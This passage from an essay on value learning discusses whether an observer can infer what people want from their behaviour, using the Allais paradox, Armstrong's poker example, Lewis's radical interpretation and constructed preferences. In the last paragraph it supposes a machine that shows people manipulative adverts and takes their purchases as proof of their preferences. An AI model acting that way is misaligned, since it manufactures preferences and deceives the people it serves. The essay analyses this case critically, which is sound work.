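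People within one culture disagree as well. In the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, people make two choices. One is between a certain million dollars and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The other is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of five million in the second. Write $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the value of one and five million to the person, and let nothing be worth 0. If the person maximises expected value, the two choices imply

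$$u_1>0.89\,u_1+0.10\,u_5,\qquad 0.10\,u_5>0.11\,u_1.$$

The first choice implies $u_5<1.1\,u_1$ and the second implies $u_5>1.1\,u_1$, so the two inequalities can't both hold. An observer who thinks that taking the certain million was a mistake will infer that the person values five million more than 1.1 times as much as one million. An observer who thinks the other choice was the mistake will infer that the person values it less than 1.1 times as much. A third might see no mistake and conclude that the person hates the thought of turning down a certain million and ending up with nothing.

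When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied this paradox in 1974, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after Slovic and Tversky argued for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that something as trivial as the order of questions can alter how people assess their own values, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. They use these findings as part of their argument that any division of behaviour into wants and mistakes depends on who makes it.

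This evidence is compatible with step 2. People's shared assumptions are enough to rule out sign reversals, and nothing in these studies suggests that some people think others reliably pursue the opposite of what they want. The disagreement is about whether a particular choice shows a bias or an unusual preference, which is also where an observer most needs help. There may still be a right answer in such cases, but the disagreement makes ordinary human judgement a poor way to find it.

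### Looking inside Alice

One response to the theorem is to study people's internal workings. The theorem concerns an observer with black-box knowledge, who knows everything a system would do but not the internal steps behind it. Knowledge of those steps is called white-box knowledge. If psychology, evolution and neuroscience could reveal the planner, the missing assumption would be empirical. Sotala takes a position of this kind in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, defining values as mental representations that encode the brain's own value function.

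Alice, the poker player who may want Bob's money or may want to flatter him by losing, shows what such knowledge could add. Her hand loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, one of the 990 pairs of cards he could have. But Bob seems very confident. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong gives her a program that combines two estimates of her chance of winning:

$$P=a\,h_1+(1-a)\,h_2.$$

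The program calculates $h_1$ from the cards and $h_2$ from Bob's manner, and $a$ is the weight it gives to the cards. Here $h_1$ is about 0.999. Suppose $h_2$ is 0.2.

| Rule in the program | Relies on the cards ($a=1$) | Relies on Bob's manner ($a=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Call if $P$ is above 0.5 (seems to want money) | Calls | Folds |
| Call if $P$ is below 0.5 (seems to want Bob to win) | Folds | Calls |

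An observer who sees Alice call can't tell which of two programs she is running, but an observer who reads the program apparently can.

The difficulty lies in the word "seems". In the program, $h_2$ is only a number that falls when Bob looks confident, and nothing identifies it as an estimate of Alice's chance of winning. (Armstrong's post at one point describes it as rising, but the program makes sense only if it falls.) Suppose Alice thinks that Bob is a bluffer who looks confident when his cards are weak. A low $h_2$ then means that she expects to have the better hand. If she relies on Bob's manner and folds, she is folding to let him win, although the table lists her as wanting money.

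Armstrong thinks further evidence can justify a particular reading. If the program lowers $h_2$ for a given manner each time Bob turns out to have had strong cards, then $h_2$ probably does estimate Alice's chances. This reading would have more support if $h_2$ also rose when her own cards were better. In another example, Alice plays a word game and keeps misjudging which words Bob associates with each other, and her model of his associations gets worse with practice. If that model belongs to a larger one that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, the better reading is that she is trying to understand him and failing, even though the model on its own looks designed to make her lose.

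Armstrong argues that observing more of Alice's behaviour would not settle the matter. An observer could see how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after a glimpse of his cards, but there could still be an agent who wants love and acts in every situation exactly like one who wants money. We dismiss this agent because it doesn't fit our idea of a human being. That reason supports the empirical position more than he seems to allow, because "no human being works like that" sounds like a claim that neuroscience could test.

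Evolution is less help in identifying the planner. Some researchers explain biases as good uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved, which might allow an observer to derive the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach assumes human goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they don't. For example, an observer who assumed that everyone wanted as many descendants as possible would have to treat using contraception as a serious mistake.

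The best objection to the empirical position is that scientists have to know what they are looking for before they can find it. Armstrong proposes looking for the mental models in which people label some outcomes as better than others. A commenter pointed out that when people model someone else, their heads also contain that person's labels. Suppose a scan shows that Alice's brain labels "Bob wins" as good. The label may reflect her own wish or her understanding of what Bob wants. Scientists need a rule for deciding whose label it is before they can use it.

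Armstrong hoped to avoid the problem by extracting the assumptions that people already use to understand each other. The same commenter objected that those assumptions are also inside people and are just as hard to identify as wants. Armstrong conceded that extracting them is no easier, but he doesn't think either task is impossible.

Scientists have often started with a rough concept and refined it as they learned more, so this objection isn't fatal. If the approach succeeds, the theorem will have described what an observer can't learn from behaviour alone. But if two ways of labelling the same brain fit equally well and nothing else could decide between them, the question would start to look like the one about the football match.

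### Rationality as part of what "want" means

Some philosophers think the missing assumption is part of the concept of wanting. Their view, interpretivism, grew out of a similar problem about language. If a foreigner points at horses and says a word we translate as "cow", the translation may be wrong, or the foreigner may be mistaking horses for cows. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time. He proposed a principle of charity, under which the interpreter prefers translations that make most of what people say true.

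Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, extended the problem to desires. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man, Karl, and wants to know what Karl believes, desires and means. Two of Lewis's principles bear on planners and rewards. Rationalization requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, which in practice means what we would believe and desire in his place.

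Rationalization and Charity together exclude the degenerate pairs. A sign reversal violates Rationalization because it gives Karl excellent reasons not to do what he does. The greedy pair fully satisfies Rationalization but violates Charity, because it implies that the man who walked into the glass door wanted to, although we wouldn't have wanted to in his place. Charity also allows for errors we would have made ourselves given the same evidence, such as failing to notice very clean glass.

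Lewis holds that these principles partly define belief and desire. A system of attitudes counts as Karl's beliefs and desires only if it roughly fits the principles. Whether people have such attitudes is then an empirical question, and there is very strong evidence that almost everyone does. On this view, someone who proposes a sign reversal is no longer using "want" in its ordinary sense, so the observer can reject the proposal without a value judgement or a new discovery.

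But value judgements may have entered through Charity, since the interpreter has to decide what Karl ought to want. Lewis admitted that this judgement is only our opinion, but asked whether we should instead go by an opinion we don't hold. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* makes the objection more precise. Three interpreters with different desires and evidence could each interpret the same person charitably and reach different conclusions, and Charity wouldn't determine which was right.

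Decision theory can derive a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences if those preferences are consistent enough. The same paper argues that this approach fails in one of three ways. Either several interpretations still fit, or the theory doesn't apply to ordinary people, or the interpreter needs information that they can't have. The Allais choices illustrate the second problem, since no values of $u_1$ and $u_5$ explain both. Lewis required people to fit his principles only approximately, but he didn't say how to weigh one departure against another.

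Interpreting the student with the late paper requires that kind of weighing. If the student was content to finish a week late, starting four weeks before the deadline was rational. If they wanted to finish early, they made a common mistake, but their wish was one most of us would share. Rationalization favours the first explanation and Charity the second.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added a consideration that could break the tie. In every working calculator of a given model, a particular state means that a certain number is in memory. Lewis argued that the state means the same in a faulty calculator of that model, even if it no longer has its usual effects. Similarly, what a person wants depends on the interpretation that works best for people in general. If the student is in the state that usually goes with wanting to be early, they want to be early, even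 if an interpreter who considered them alone would conclude otherwise.

If several interpretations fit equally well overall, Lewis accepted that a person's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict. He suggested that we might then attribute to the person only what all the interpretations agree on, which is how Skalse and colleagues treat rewards that fit the same data. His example was a compulsive thief whose desires are so confused that no interpretation fits them perfectly. He refused to believe that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still conflict. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that philosophers had overlooked a principle. He would presumably have said the same about the theorem, since it requires only that a pair reproduce the behaviour. But he could dismiss any counterexample this way.

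Armstrong goes further than Lewis, writing in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that having preferences "is not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that people adopt for a purpose. An observer who wants to predict behaviour can check the interpretation against what happens, but one who wants to help someone has no such check. Armstrong thinks a superintelligent machine could predict people perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

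A reader called Veedrac replied that he does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be factually mistaken. He compared reward functions to temperature scales. We could assign larger numbers to hotter things or to colder things, and neither choice would be simpler, but some things would still be hotter than others. Davidson had likewise compared conflicting interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales.

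The temperature analogy shows that freedom to choose a scale doesn't make the thing measured unreal. But a reversed scale is harmless only if everyone who uses it knows which end is hot. An assistant that maximises a reversed reward function will do the opposite of what the person wants. With temperature, anyone can find the hot end by touching something. Veedrac thinks feelings such as suffering could establish the direction of preferences in the same way. That is persuasive for agony, but it is much less clear that any feeling determines whether the student wanted to finish early.

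### Preferences that form when someone asks

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose a woman chooses a 90 per cent chance of 10 pounds over a 10 per cent chance of 90 pounds. When asked to price them, she values the safer gamble at 8 pounds and the riskier one at 15. Such results led many psychologists to conclude that people construct many of their preferences when they need them, in ways that depend on the question.

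An observer who believes in a single underlying preference can still describe her behaviour. Let $V_f$ be how much more she appears to value the safer gamble when she faces task $f$, $R$ the true difference in value to her, and $b_f$ the bias that the task introduces:

$$V_f=R+b_f.$$

Her prices give $V_{\text{price}}=-7$. Suppose further tests show that her choices correspond to $V_{\text{choose}}=2$. As in the canteen with pulls of any size, every value of $R$ fits, and a third task would have its own bias. But someone who thinks she constructed her preferences will say that only the two values of $V_f$ exist, so there is no $R$ for the observer to find.

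The anchoring experiment with social security numbers fits this view well. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called the preferences it revealed "arbitrarily coherent" because the amounts people offered were partly arbitrary, but people still tended to offer more for better products. They may have had real preferences between two wines without having a particular price in mind for either. Most people would probably agree that their social security number shouldn't affect what they pay for wine, but it doesn't follow that they had a true price for the number to distort.

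The most serious objection is that not all preferences can be constructed in response to questions. People want to take their hand off a hot stove whether or not anyone asks them. Even constructed answers must be based on something, and more stable wants could limit what people are willing to say. The view is more convincing for unfamiliar questions and exact amounts than for strong, familiar wants, such as food or relief from pain. If that is right, part of the theorem's ambiguity exists because the observer doesn't know what the person wants, and part because there is no fact to know, and behaviour alone won't distinguish the two.

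Constructed preferences also give whoever asks the questions some control over the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) study whether developers can get people to express preferences that fit a chosen formula more closely. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's comparisons.) They assume that each person has a reward function that nobody can observe, and try to get people to express it in a form the algorithm can use. If a person has no such function for a particular question, the same procedure would produce data that fit the formula equally well, but it would be creating the preference it was supposed to measure.

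Armstrong and Mindermann consider a more extreme case, in which a machine shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They say an action overrides a person's reward function if it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. This definition distinguishes an informative advert from a manipulative one only if the person already had a reward function that covered the product. If they had no preference until the advert appeared, the definition can't distinguish helping them form a preference from imposing one on them.
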